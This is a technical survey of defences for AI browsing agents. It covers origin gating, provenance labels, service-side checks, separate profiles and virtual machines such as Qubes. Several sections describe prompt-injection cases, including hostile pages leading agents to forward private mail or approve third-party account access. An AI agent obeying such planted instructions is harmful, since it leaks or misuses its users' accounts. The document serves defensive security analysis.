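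For the email task, the news site would be read-only and Gmail would be writable. If the article contained an instruction to open the user's bank, the gating function should block it, because the bank has nothing to do with summarising an article. The agent also could not follow an instruction to post part of the inbox as a comment on the news site, because it has no permission to type there. But origin sets would not stop the agent from forwarding a private message to a stranger, because that involves only Gmail, where it can both read and write.

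Chrome has other checks for such cases. A second model sees a description of each proposed action, but no raw web content, and can veto actions that do not serve the user's goal. The agent also tries to get the user's permission before it sends a message or makes a purchase. In the email task, asking permission helps only if the user notices the wrong recipient.

Origin sets can also interfere with legitimate work. If the article embeds a chart from another site, the summary will leave it out unless the gating function approves that site. If the article links to the study it describes, the function has to determine whether the study is relevant without access to the article's text. Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an address can contain private data, so a link to an unlisted document might fail.

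Parker wrote in December 2025 that the first version in Chrome tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected users' tasks before tuning them. With a single set, the agent could presumably type on any site it had to read, including in the news site's comment box.

Google still describes the same approach. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) said that Chrome limits an agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task", but it did not distinguish origins the agent can read from those it can write to. It also said that auto browse stops for approval before it finalises a contract, makes a payment or sends a mass email. Companies can set their own limits with lists of allowed and blocked sites, according to Google's *Gemini in Chrome*.

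There is little outside evidence about origin sets. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how the gating function judges relevance, or how well it resists malicious input. They saw Gemini in Chrome read frames from other origins, which the full design should prevent unless the function has approved those origins. Their tests do not show whether it had approved them or whether Chrome was not yet checking frames. Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives figures for how often the gating function errs. Google pays up to $20,000 for demonstrated breaches. The Hacker News (2025) reported that these include injections that make the agent act without confirmation or take data without giving the user an effective chance to object.

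A growing number of people depend on these checks. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* that Google had brought auto browse to subscribers in India on desktop and Android by October 2026. On Android, Chrome's site isolation has mainly covered sites that users log in to, so the boundary beneath the agent is weaker than on desktop.

### Counting the origins an agent has read

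Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule that does not require anyone to judge relevance. The browser keeps a list of the origins whose content has entered the chat. The agent's right to make requests depends on the length of the list:

- If the list is empty, the agent can make requests freely.
- If it contains one origin, the agent can make requests only to that origin.
- If it contains two or more, the agent can make no requests at all, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

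Each attached file counts as a separate origin.

This rule would stop the email task halfway. Once the agent had read the article, it could contact only the news site. It could show the user the summary, but the user would have to paste it into Gmail. If the user had shared both tabs at the start, the agent could make no requests, so it could not send the message.

In return, a hostile article could not make the agent open the user's mail or bank, or send the chat to an attacker's server. The rule does not prevent leaks within a single site. In the Instagram attack, for example, the agent could still send the stolen text through Instagram's own chat.

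This restriction is a serious obstacle to any task that involves several sites. An agent that had read one washing-machine shop's site could not open a second. Web search is awkward too, because search results come from many sources. Trail of Bits would count a search as several origins and allow it only when the list is empty. Taken literally, this would let the agent search but not open any of the results.

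Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea, which labels everything the agent writes with every origin it has read. The labels were often wrong, because an agent may read one site and then do unrelated work on another, and in use they would trigger many needless warnings. Their own system, SOPGuard, tries to work out which sources the agent actually used. It labels each piece of text with its origin. When the agent produces something new from earlier items, such as a summary, the result gets the labels

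*O* = ⋃ *O*ⱼ, for all *j* in *J*

Here *J* is the set of earlier items that went into the new text, and *O*ⱼ is the set of labels on item *j*. If any label in *O* differs from the origin of the page where the agent is about to write, SOPGuard stops and asks the user.

In the email task, the summary has the news site's label and Gmail has a different origin, so SOPGuard shows the user a warning that names both sites. The user can let the task continue with one click. SOPGuard would also warn the user if the agent tried to enter text from the inbox on the news site. It would not warn the user if the agent copied one private email into another, because the text and the page would have the same origin.

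SOPGuard eliminated violations in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. BrowserOS completed about as many tasks as before but took 2–6% longer. However, SOPGuard relies on the agent's own model to find *J*, and that model has read the untrusted pages. With the two stronger models, the labels scored at least 0.955 when compared with human annotators' labels, where 1 is a perfect match. The design also depends on users reading the warnings. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite research in which people did not reliably notice warnings and grew tired of repeated permission requests.

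### Checking actions at the service

Rules about origins cannot separate good actions from bad ones on the same site. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) presents two tests where this matters. In one, the user asked for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A note on the page led the agent to another origin, where it approved a third party's access to the user's account. In the other, the user asked the agent to finish the set-up tasks listed in a guide. The guide supplied an outside address, and the agent registered that address to receive the account's billing events.

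Without a defence, agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs. These attacks required more than one action, so Lee and colleagues' failure with longer instructions gives little reason to think newer agents are safe from them. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that only the user's task could authorise access, 7 of 10 access attacks still succeeded.

Chrome's gating function might have blocked the first attack, since approving access is unrelated to writing a summary. In the second, the agent needed the settings page for its task, and the harm came from the address it entered there. Hossen therefore placed the check at the service that carries out the action. Before the agent starts, the service receives the exact values authorised for the user's task, such as the account and the application that may access it. The service then rejects any request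 with other values. This check blocked all 70 attacks in which it was used and allowed all 73 authorised actions.

A mail service could apply the same idea by accepting only messages to the recipient that the user named. This would stop the agent from forwarding private mail to a stranger, though the agent could still put private text in an email to the named recipient. It would also block some reasonable requests, such as sending a summary to an article's author when the address isn't known until the agent reads the page. Hossen ran the tests on a purpose-built server. Real services would have to accept lists of allowed values, and someone would have to turn each user's request into the right values.

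### Browsing without logins

A simpler fix is to give the agent a browser in which the user is not logged in to anything. Trail of Bits recommends this as a short-term measure, using a separate browser instance that does not share cookies, history or storage with the user's own. OpenAI offered an optional logged-out mode in Atlas. According to OpenAI, the agent in this mode did not use existing cookies and was not logged in to any of the user's accounts without specific approval.

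When the agent is logged out of the user's accounts, it can read a public article and summarize it, but it cannot email the summary from the user's Gmail account or read an article that requires a subscription. An attacker who hides instructions in the article cannot use the agent to get into the user's inbox or bank account, but could still falsify the summary or obtain whatever the user had written in the chat. Once the user logs in to Gmail to finish the task, the mail account is exposed again, but the bank account is not.

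OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it was withdrawing its Atlas browser, ten months after its launch (Hale, *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*, 2026). Some of the agent's features moved to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension (MediaPost, *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes*, 2026). In October OpenAI upgraded the extension to read the user's open tabs and act on websites (International Business Times, *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*, 2026).

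OpenAI also runs a cloud browser, which works on a remote machine instead of the user's computer. At first it could not sign in to any site. Notebookcheck reported in August 2026 that the agent can now sign in by stopping at the login page, where the user enters the password in a secure form. Voorhees (2026), in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, explained that the feature is meant to keep credentials from the model. But an agent that is logged in to Gmail can misuse the account without knowing the password.

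Brave has taken a middle course. According to Wiz's *Agentic Browser Security*, a review of products at the end of 2025, Brave's agent works in a separate browser profile with its own cookies and storage. A user could log in to mail there so that the agent can send the summary, and keep the bank login in the main profile.

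## Browser profiles, container tabs and account sync

Brave gives its agent a separate browser profile, a feature that browsers have had for many years. A profile is a separate set of cookies, history, passwords and extensions within one browser installation. A container tab separates less, keeping only its cookies and site storage apart from those of other tabs in the same profile. Either can keep a bank login away from a shopping agent, but how well it works depends on whether the threat is a website, another person at the keyboard or a program that controls the browser.

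### Containers, profiles and contexts

Firefox creates containers with a small change to the same-origin policy. It adds a number that identifies the container to the scheme, host and port that make up an origin. In an example that Mozilla gave in 2017, Gmail has this origin in a work container:

(2, https, mail.google.com, 443)

In a personal container the first number is 1. Because the origins differ, Firefox does not send the work cookies from the personal tab, and Gmail shows its login page there.

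Containers also block some cross-site request forgery. Mozilla's design page, *Security/Contextual Identity Project/Containers*, describes a user who does all their banking in one container and clicks a hostile link on Facebook in another. The link can still make the browser send a forged request to the bank, but the request fails because the second container doesn't have the bank's cookies.

Containers still share much else. Mozilla deliberately gave them all the same saved passwords and form data, and listed history and bookmarks as items it had not separated yet. Digital Citizen's *firefox container tabs* lists downloads, extensions and the computer's network address as shared too. An extension that can read every page can therefore read pages in every container. For an agent, the shared passwords may matter more. A shopping container has no bank cookie, but if Firefox offers to fill in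 the bank password there, the agent may be only a click or two from logging in.

A Mozilla extension lets users assign sites to containers, route a container through a virtual private network (VPN) and restrict it to chosen sites. According to Mozilla's *Multi-Account Containers*, Firefox still loads any other site, but opens it outside the container in an ordinary tab, with whatever logins the user's ordinary tabs have. An agent that can follow a link into that tab would leave its compartment and gain access to those logins.

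Chrome profiles separate more. Chromium's *User Data Directory* explains that each profile has its own folder inside a user data directory, which also holds data for the whole installation. Pages from different profiles never share a renderer process, but profiles in the same directory share the main browser process. A missing check in that process, like those Drescher and colleagues found between sites, could in principle expose one profile to another. Starting Chrome with a different data directory opens a second browser with its own main process.

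Programs that control a browser often use temporary contexts, which resemble private windows. Each context has its own cookies and site storage, which the browser discards when the program closes the context.

According to the Android version of *Manage Chrome with multiple profiles*, a device can have only one Chrome profile, so people who share it need separate Android user accounts. Many employers set up a work profile, a second set of apps and data that the employer manages. Android gives the work copy of Chrome its own storage and user ID, and stops either copy from reading the other's files. A work profile is more like a second account on a computer than a second profile in a browser.

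The table shows what each arrangement separates by default.

| | Firefox container | Chrome profile | Automation context | Separate data directory | Android work profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| History | Shared | Separate | Not kept | Separate | Separate |
| Saved passwords | Shared | Separate | Varies by tool | Separate | Separate |
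| Extensions | Shared | Separate | Varies by tool | Separate | Rarely available |
| Network address | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Main browser process | Shared | Shared | Shared | Separate | Separate |

### Convenience or security boundary

When Google introduced Chrome profiles, Callahan (2011) wrote that they were not intended to secure data against other people using the computer, since switching between them takes "a couple of clicks". Callahan advised anyone who wanted real protection to use operating system accounts. Google's current help page, *Manage Chrome with multiple profiles*, still warns that anyone with the device can switch to any profile on it. Brave added containers in July 2026 and described them as "a convenience feature", because its browser already prevented sites from sharing storage.

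Profiles also do not protect against other software on the computer. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* places attacks by programs running under the user's own account outside the browser's threat model. Such a program can alter the browser and read any file the user owns. A profile may therefore be a useful boundary for an agent that can only click and type in web pages, but a coding agent with a terminal can directly open the folder that holds another profile's data.

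Automation contexts separate websites from each other, but *When your user is an AI agent*, a personal post by a developer of Chrome's debugging tools, explains why that is not enough. Agents usually control Chrome through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, a debugging interface. The protocol has no passwords of its own and treats any program that connects as trusted. A connected program can read all the browser's cookies, including those that scripts on a page cannot read, and run code in any open page.

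The developer's team added contexts with separate storage for uses such as testing a chat application with two users signed in at once. The team did not design them as a security boundary. According to *When your user is an AI agent*, the contexts share a process and a debugging connection, and any program with that connection can find and control the tabs in every context.

Suppose one agent compares washing machines while another handles a refund, each in its own context of the same browser. A hostile shop's scripts cannot read the second agent's cookies. But if the shop's text hijacks the first agent, and the debugging connection is fully open to that agent, the first agent can enter the second agent's tabs. A developer could prevent this by giving the first agent a narrower set of tools, but the protection would then come from the tools, not the context.

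The post recommends a separate data directory and a separate Chrome process wherever several agents or users share a machine. Chrome has enforced part of this since version 136 by blocking its command-line switches from enabling remote debugging on the default data directory. Google's *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* explains that attackers had increasingly used debugging to steal cookies, and that a non-standard directory has a different encryption key.

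The post's claim that nothing can leak between the debugging session and the user's real profile is too strong for an agent that can also run commands, because the same operating-system user owns both directories. The developer points out earlier in the post that a coding agent could open Chrome's cookie file from a terminal. Encryption may make the file harder to use, but Chromium does not promise to protect it from software running as the user.

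Developers sometimes want an agent to work in their everyday profile, for instance to debug a page that requires a login. Since Chrome 144, they can allow this by turning on a setting and then approving each connection. The approval ends when the tool disconnects or the browser restarts, and a banner stays visible while the tool is connected. Users have asked for longer approvals, but the Chrome team replied that it had no simple way to offer them without also exposing the user's data to other programs on the machine.

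Chrome for Testing, a version of the browser made for automation, still has the older, more permissive debugging behaviour. But it does not update itself, and according to Chromium's FAQ, it is unsafe for any untrusted website. Developers can use it to test their own pages, but it is a poor choice for an agent that visits unfamiliar shops.

### How sync extends a profile

Sync copies a profile's data to an online account and from there to the user's other devices. According to a Google help page, a Chrome user who signs in to a new profile with a Google account can save bookmarks, passwords and other settings to that account. According to another version of the page, Chrome copies this data and the user's history automatically when sync is on. Extensions can sync too, so one that a user installs at home can end up running in their browser at work.

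Sync therefore allows damage to spread between a profile, its account and every other device that uses that account. A thief who gets into the account may obtain passwords that the user saved at work, and a malicious extension from a home computer may be able to read pages that the user opens at work. Removing the profile from one computer erases its data there, but not the copies that other devices have already received.

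### The Okta and Cisco breaches

Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, suffered a breach in 2023 that began with a saved password. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) reported that an employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop. The username and password of a service account, an account meant for software, had been saved to that Google account. The service account could view and update customer support cases.

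Okta thought someone had most likely obtained the service account's password by breaking into the employee's Google account or a personal device, but it did not establish which. From September 28 to October 17, an intruder used the account to read support files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1% of Okta's total. Some of the files were recordings of browser traffic that contained session tokens, which the intruder used to take over the Okta sessions of five customers.

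Okta's customers noticed the intrusion before Okta did. The password-manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity on September 29, and the security company BeyondTrust on October 2. Okta searched its logs for 14 days without finding the downloads, because the intruder had opened the files in a way that produced a different type of log entry. On October 13, BeyondTrust gave Okta a suspicious network address, which led Okta to the service account. Okta disabled the account on October 17.

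In late November, Krebs on Security (2023) reported that the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly all users of Okta's customer support system. One password had synced from a work browser to a personal account, and the intruder used it to enter the support system, where files contained other companies' logins. The breach required no flaw in Chrome's profiles, because the password left through sync, which Chrome provides on purpose.

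Okta then configured Chrome on its laptops to refuse sign-in with a personal Google profile. This closes the path the password took, but it works better against accidents than against determined employees. Chromium's FAQ says that company policies in Chrome are not a security boundary by default, and that a local user bypassing one is generally not a security bug. Okta also began tying its administrators' session tokens to their network location, so an administrator has to log in again if the network changes. This should make a token stolen from a support file much less useful on an attacker's computer.

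Something similar had happened a year earlier at Cisco, which makes networking equipment. According to Cisco Talos (2022), the company's security research group, an employee had turned on password sync in Chrome and saved a Cisco password in the browser. An attacker took over the employee's personal Google account and obtained the password. Cisco also required approval on a second device, so the attacker phoned the employee, posing as trusted support organisations, and sent repeated approval requests until the employee accepted one.

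The attacker gained administrator access and reached the servers that manage Cisco's employee logins. They took login data from those servers, along with the contents of one employee's online folder, which Cisco described as not sensitive. Cisco found no evidence that they had reached critical systems, such as those used for product development. It reset passwords across the company, but the attacker kept trying to get back in, mainly by targeting employees who might have changed only one character of their old password.

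More recent cases are harder to find. Green (2026) reviews the problem in *Browser sync attacks* for Push Security, which sells protection against it, and names no breach later than the 2024 thefts from customers of the cloud data company Snowflake. Attackers got into about 165 customers' systems with valid passwords that malware had collected from employees' and contractors' computers. Some of the contractors had also used their computers for games and pirated software. The attackers did not need sync because they could take passwords directly from the infected computers, but the cause was again a mixture of work and personal use.

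Green says that a missing second login step enabled or worsened all three breaches, but Cisco had such a step. Approval requests protect an account only if its owner refuses those they did not start. This should worry anyone who plans to supervise an agent through frequent permission prompts, although Cisco's attacker also phoned the employee, which a web page cannot do.

### Why people mix their profiles

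The Okta employee had the wrong profile open on a work laptop. Mozilla's research suggests that many people would not see the point of keeping profiles apart. Its design page for containers says that many users have only one account per website and do not divide their online lives into work, home and banking. Mozilla also expected that people who tried containers might not understand why a site they had logged in to in one container asked them to log in again in another, or why pages they had opened at home appeared in their work history.

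Mozilla tested an early version of containers by asking people to think aloud while they used it, and described their understanding as "a resounding kinda". Many worried more than a typical security engineer would about people around them, such as a nosy roommate or boss, but containers don't stop someone who uses the same browser. Others overlooked the privacy features but liked containers for organising their tabs.

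Mozilla's *Test Pilot Containers Requirements* (2016), the plan for a larger trial, drew on user tests of containers and Chrome's profile switcher. It concluded that containers were clearly useful to people with several accounts, but that the research hadn't settled whether they belonged in Firefox. Containers were available as an extension for years before Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026) listed them as a new built-in feature in July. *Temporary Containers*, an extension that automatically opens pages in containers and deletes the containers after use, has about 10,700 users, a tiny share of Firefox's total.

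Switching between profiles may be the larger obstacle. In *Family Accounts*, Egelman, Brush and Inkpen (2008) studied 16 families who shared a home computer, half with individual profiles and half with a single one. Their design let people change profiles without interrupting what they were doing, and family members tended to switch to their own. These profiles covered the whole computer, but having to find another browser window and reopen a page is the same kind of interruption.

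Links cause trouble because they usually open in whichever profile or container the user is already in. A member of a security forum who tried Brave's containers in June 2026 complained in the thread *Brave is getting Container support* that a site they had put in a personal container did not return there when they opened it from another tab. One complaint is weak evidence of how common this is, and there seem to be no published figures on how often people open links in the wrong profile.

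Some people sign in to several accounts in one browser profile, which many websites allow. *A Study of the Multiple Sign-in Feature in Web* found that most Google and Dropbox products do not adequately distinguish between these accounts. A server may deny a user access to a document because it checks the wrong account's permissions. An agent in that browser could also be denied access or, worse, send a message from the wrong address.

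Developers also give up separation. JetBrains' programming tools open Chrome with a fresh profile for debugging sessions, and some users miss their extensions and settings. JetBrains' *Javascript Debugger* suggests saving the preferred data in a new directory and debugging there. This satisfies Chrome's rule about the default directory, but if the saved data includes the user's logins, the debugger can still reach them.

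### Giving an agent its own profile

An agent may be easier to keep in the right profile than a person, because the software that starts each session can choose the profile and nobody has to remember to switch windows. The washing-machine comparison can run in an empty profile that the software deletes afterwards. If the user later asks for a refund, the software can open another profile that is logged in only to the shop.

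The agent's profile should not sync with the user's account. If a user tired of entering passwords signs in to the agent's browser with their main Google account, sync could bring over the saved passwords that the separate profile was meant to exclude. The agent might not be able to use them freely, since *When your user is an AI agent* says that the model in Chrome's own agent cannot directly read stored passwords and that the user must confirm each sign-in. But a hurried user might approve the use of a bank password, so it is safer to keep that password out of the profile.

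Whoever sets up a profile also has to decide how long it lasts. The browser-automation project Playwright offers agents a tool with its own profile folder. According to a change in the project's documentation, the folder persists between sessions unless the user deletes it. This spares the user from logging in each time, but a hijacked agent may find a login left over from an earlier task. Cookies and site storage can persist even if the agent's own memory starts empty.

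A new profile can start out logged in, because Windows can automatically sign people in to Microsoft services with the account they use for the computer. Mozilla turns this off in containers by default. Anyone who sets up an agent's profile on a work computer should check whether automatic sign-in is on.

An agent in a separate profile is still on the user's network and shares the user's network address, so Okta's defence against stolen tokens would not stop the agent if it were hijacked. The agent may also be able to open the home router's settings page. Firefox now requires websites to get permission before they connect to devices on the local network, but this rule may not apply to an agent that opens the router's page in a tab, because the agent is acting as the user.

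For an agent that works only in web pages, a separate browser data directory with no sync and few logins removes most of what an attacker could reach, and it takes little memory or effort. An agent that can run commands needs a boundary outside the browser. A separate operating-system account is the simplest option, and it can deny the agent access to the user's files, including all browser profiles.

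## Virtual machines as compartments

A separate operating-system account can keep an agent out of the user's files, but both accounts run on the same kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. An attacker who exploits a kernel flaw from the agent's account can take over the whole computer. In a virtual machine, the agent's programs run on their own kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel controls only that virtual machine. To get further, the attacker needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the software layer that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, or in something else the machines share, such as the processor.

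### How a hypervisor separates machines

On an ordinary computer, the kernel gives each process a table that translates the addresses the process uses into places in physical memory. One process cannot read another's memory because its table has no entry for it. The kernel in a virtual machine keeps such tables too, but the processor puts the result through a second table, which the hypervisor controls:

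address in a program → address in the virtual machine → address in physical memory

The virtual machine's kernel can change the first translation but not the second. An attacker with full control of that kernel therefore still cannot address memory that the hypervisor has assigned to another virtual machine. Devices need a similar restriction, because some, such as network cards, can write to memory without using the processor's tables. A chip component called the IOMMU limits each device to the memory of the virtual machine that uses it.

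A system container is a group of processes isolated from other processes that share the same kernel. The kernel shows each container only its own files, processes and network connections. A container starts almost at once and uses little extra memory because it doesn't need its own kernel. But programs in every container send requests directly to the shared kernel. Linux accepts several hundred kinds of request, and a serious flaw in how it handles one of them may expose all the containers. A hypervisor accepts fewer kinds of request from its virtual machines, so it has less code that could contain such a flaw.

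### Work, personal and disposable machines in Qubes OS

Qubes OS, a free desktop operating system, divides one computer into many virtual machines, called qubes. It runs them on Xen, an open-source hypervisor that is common in data centres. A user might have one qube for work, one for personal mail, one for banking and one for passwords that has no network connection. Windows from all the qubes appear on the same desktop, with coloured borders that show which qube each window belongs to.

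Qubes also offers disposable virtual machines, which it deletes when the user has finished with them. An agent could compare washing machines online in one of these while the user's mail stayed in the personal qube. If a malicious shop website exploited the browser, the attacker would lose access when Qubes deleted the virtual machine. To email the result to a landlord, the user would have to copy the text to the personal qube themselves, because copying between qubes requires deliberate key presses.

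Most qubes get their programs from a template, a master copy of the system files. If malware changes the system files in a qube, those changes disappear when the qube restarts. The user's own files persist, and so can anything an attacker hides among them.

Programs inside one qube have little protection from each other. In January 2026 Qubes OS told users that a new Xen advisory did not matter to them because it affected only isolation within a virtual machine, and Qubes does not rely on that isolation for security. Two agent sessions in the same qube are therefore in the same compartment, like two sessions in one browser profile.

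A privileged machine called dom0 manages all the others and draws the desktop. Whoever controls dom0 controls the computer, so Qubes gives it no network connection and keeps risky hardware away from it. Qubes assigns the network card to a separate qube. An attacker who breaks in through a faulty Wi-Fi driver lands in a machine that holds none of the user's documents and has about as much power as the owner of a hostile Wi-Fi hotspot. Another qube handles USB devices, but that qube can read anything typed on a USB keyboard.

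Some code still has to connect dom0 to the other qubes. The part that displays their windows adds about 2,500 lines of C to dom0, according to project documentation cited in *Qubes OS Security in the Public Record* (De Gregorio, 2026). That is small enough for one person to read. Qubes also depends on Xen and the processor, which are much larger.

### Fifteen years of security bulletins

The Qubes project publishes a signed bulletin whenever it finds that a flaw affects its users' security. De Gregorio examined all 109 bulletins from May 2011 to August 2025 and traced 87 (80%) to Xen, processors or other components from outside the project. The other 22 concerned code that the Qubes developers maintain. De Gregorio classified the bulletins by words in their titles, then read 30 in full and confirmed the classification of 29.

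This is roughly what the design should produce, since Qubes has little privileged code of its own. It doesn't show that Qubes's code is better written than Xen's. More researchers probably look for flaws in Xen and the processors, because cloud companies depend on them too.

The number of bulletins jumped in early 2015, and the quarterly rate afterwards was 2.8 times the earlier one. To find out whether it kept rising, De Gregorio modelled λₜ, the expected number of bulletins in year *t*, as

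log λₜ = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂(*t* − 2018)₊

The last bracket is zero until 2018 and then equals the number of years since 2018, so the logarithm changes by β₁ a year before 2018 and by β₁ + β₂ a year after it. With complete years only, the later slope was −0.001, a fall of about 0.1% a year. With the first part of 2025 included, the fall was about 6% a year, which could easily be chance. Seven complete years are too few to rule out a modest trend in either direction.

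The total was flat, but the subjects of the bulletins changed. Of the 73 bulletins since the start of 2018, 23 concerned processor side channels or updates to processors' built-in code. No bulletins covered these subjects before 2018, the year researchers disclosed Spectre.

De Gregorio also reports that 113 of the 464 advisories Xen had published by January 2026 affected Qubes. When Qubes announced its *Xen Security Advisory (XSA) Tracker* in 2017, it counted only 17 of 203, so about 37% of the advisories since then have affected Qubes. Processor flaws probably account for part of the increase, because Xen publishes advisories for those too, but Qubes may also have changed how it judges which advisories affect it.

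De Gregorio stresses that these figures count published advisories, not break-ins. They omit undiscovered flaws and unnoticed attacks. One bulletin can cover many flaws, and the tracker leaves out flaws that only let a virtual machine crash the computer. The figures therefore cannot give the chance that an attacker will escape from a qube in a given year. They are better evidence of which parts of the system need watching.

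### More bulletins in 2026

The flat period seems to be over. Qubes OS lists bulletins up to number 116, from July 2026. Intruder's *CVE-2026-119783*, a security company's automated summary of a Xen flaw, mentions number 125. If the numbering has no gaps, the project issued at least 16 bulletins by the end of November.

| Year | Bulletins |
|---|---:|
| 2018 | 9 |
| 2019 | 11 |
| 2020 | 7 |
| 2021 | 11 |
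| 2022 | 13 |
| 2023 | 11 |
| 2024 | 8 |
| 2025 | 3 |
| 2026, to the end of November | at least 16 |

The first seven bulletins of 2026 all concerned other projects' work: three were about Xen, three about processors and one about a screen-locking program. Xen has been publishing advisories faster. Its advisory numbers rose from 479 in January to 535 in late November, after fewer than 500 in the previous fifteen years. CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Xen* (2026), a notice from the French government's computer emergency team, covers eight advisories that Xen released on one day in October.

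AI may explain some of this. According to The Hacker News' *Xen Hypervisor Flaws Let One Malicious VM Read and Write Any Other* (2026), Xen credited Anthropic with using its Claude model to find two of the year's worst flaws, which had been in every version since 4.6, released in 2015. The flaws were just as dangerous before anyone announced them, so a year with many bulletins may leave Xen safer than one with few. But attackers can use AI to search the same public code.

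Many Xen advisories still don't affect Qubes. *XSAs released on 2026-07-28* lists nine that don't, at least five of them because Qubes doesn't use the faulty feature, and four that do. Anyone who builds virtual machines for agents can get the same benefit by leaving out features the agents don't need.

A published fix takes time to reach users. De Gregorio checked five bulletins from 2019 to 2025 and found that each fix was available for testing on the day of the announcement but would reach the stable version only about two weeks later. Attackers can study the flaw during that time. Fixes to Xen also require restarting dom0, which means restarting the whole computer and interrupting any agent session on it.

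### Hypervisor memory errors

The two flaws that Anthropic found let one virtual machine read and change the memory of any other, including dom0. Xen can copy data between virtual machines, and each machine sets permissions for the parts of its memory that others may use. When Xen copied several items at once, it reused earlier permission checks to save time, and in some cases it failed to check again when it should have. Most of the site isolation bypasses in Chrome and Firefox had a similar cause, a missing check in the privileged part of the browser.

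Xen released patches on 3 November and said there was no other way to prevent the attack. Its advisory mentions no attacks that used the flaws. Separate work, personal and disposable machines would have done little to protect a Qubes user without the patches, because an attacker in any one of them could have reached all the others.

Errors in the second translation table can have similar effects. The processor keeps copies of recent translations to avoid looking them up each time. If the hypervisor takes memory away from a machine but an old copy of the translation remains, the machine may still be able to use that memory after the hypervisor has given it to another machine. In March, a bulletin that Linux Compatible reposted described a flaw of this kind on Intel processors. Intruder's *CVE-2026-119782* describes another, which Xen disclosed on 26 November.

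### Virtual devices and shared services

A virtual machine needs a disk, a network card and other devices, and software outside the machine usually imitates them. That software processes whatever the machine sends it, so a bug in it can let an attacker inside the machine escape.

In March 2025 Broadcom patched three flaws in its VMware virtual-machine software and said it had information suggesting that someone had already exploited them. One was in a virtual device for communicating with the host (the computer that runs the virtual machines). An attacker with administrator rights inside a virtual machine could use this flaw to run code on the host. Coding agents often have administrator rights in their virtual machines so that they can install software. An attacker who hijacks such an agent with hidden instructions therefore already has the access that this kind of escape requires.

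Where the device software runs affects how much an escape exposes. OpenNET's *Уязвимость в Xen, не исключающая повышение привилегий* (November 2026) reported three memory errors in the driver that provides network connections to Xen's virtual machines, one of which might let an attacker run code in the kernel that runs the driver. On many Xen servers that kernel belongs to dom0, but in Qubes it belongs to one of the qubes that handle networking, so the attacker would need another flaw to reach the user's documents.

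Qubes' own services can also let attackers through. Qubes OS's *QSB-118* (2026) describes a flaw in the tool that copies files from dom0 to another qube. If the copy failed, dom0 displayed an error message containing text from the receiving qube that it had not properly cleaned. An attacker who controlled that qube could therefore run a command in dom0 and take over the computer, but only if the user chose to copy a file there. The attack used a channel that Qubes provides on purpose and did not involve Xen. The developers fixed the flaw in August.

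SecureDrop Workstation, which journalists use to read documents from anonymous sources, is built on Qubes. SecureDrop's *Advisory* of 19 November reported a related flaw in the code that connects USB devices automatically, which let a compromised qube attach any device to itself. The developers knew of no attacks. The automatic connection saved journalists a manual step every time they plugged in a drive, but it added a channel between qubes that the developers had to secure.

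### Side channels in shared processors

Virtual machines that take turns on a processor share its caches and prediction circuits, so side-channel attacks such as Spectre can work between them even if the hypervisor has no bugs. Qubes switches off hyper-threading, a feature that lets two programs use one processor core at the same time. This removes some opportunities for such attacks, but slows the computer when many programs are busy.

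All three Qubes bulletins in 2025 concerned processors. The May bulletin covered several branch prediction flaws, the July one covered the "Transitive Scheduler Attacks", and the August one passed on updates from Intel. In April 2026, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center disclosed a leak through the circuit that divides numbers. Warp2Search's *Floating Point Divider State Sampling update for Qubes OS* explains that attackers could use it to infer data from other virtual machines, but only on AMD's older Zen and Zen+ processors. Two more bulletins followed in May, one on an Intel flaw that exposed data and one on an AMD fault that corrupted a cache of decoded instructions.

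Software updates can limit these leaks but often cannot remove their cause, which is in the chip. For an agent that only reads public shop pages, the remaining risk seems small compared with the chance that it will follow a hostile instruction. If the user keeps valuable secrets on the same computer, a separate physical machine would be safer, because the agent would not share a processor with those secrets.

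The danger can also come from the host, which can normally read everything in its virtual machines. This matters if the agent runs in someone else's data centre. AMD sells processors that encrypt a virtual machine's memory to protect it from the host. However, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two attacks that expose data in these machines. One, Mior, also lets the host change the machine's memory and forge the reports meant to prove the machine is genuine.

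### What Qubes costs its users

The best evidence about daily life with virtual machines comes from *Results of Qubes OS User Survey 2026* (Marczykowska-Górecka, 2026), which received answers from 1,855 people, including 1,322 current and 284 former users. Respondents praised Qubes, but one of the survey's main findings was that it "can be extremely annoying to configure". They wanted faster graphics and an easier way to set up a qube for a virtual private network. They also had trouble finding compatible hardware, which is becoming more expensive.

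Hardware was already a problem in 2020, when many people surveyed gave it as a reason for avoiding or leaving Qubes. Marczykowska-Górecka explained in *Qubes Survey* that the team did not have enough people to test and fix every combination of parts. Qubes needs a processor with an IOMMU and other virtualization features, and working Linux drivers for the graphics and Wi-Fi.

Each running qube also needs memory for its own operating system, and the project recommends 16 GB in total. Starting a qube takes several seconds because a whole system has to boot, which is a nuisance if the user only wants to open a link. Qubes 4.3 can start disposable machines in advance, much as Chrome keeps a spare renderer process ready, but the waiting machines take up memory.

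Graphics are slow in Qubes for security reasons. Sharing one graphics card among several virtual machines would require a large amount of complicated code, so by default Qubes draws their windows without the card's help. Video and games are affected most. An agent that uses a language model on a remote server can work without a graphics card, but a user who wants to run the model on their own computer would have to give the card to a single qube.

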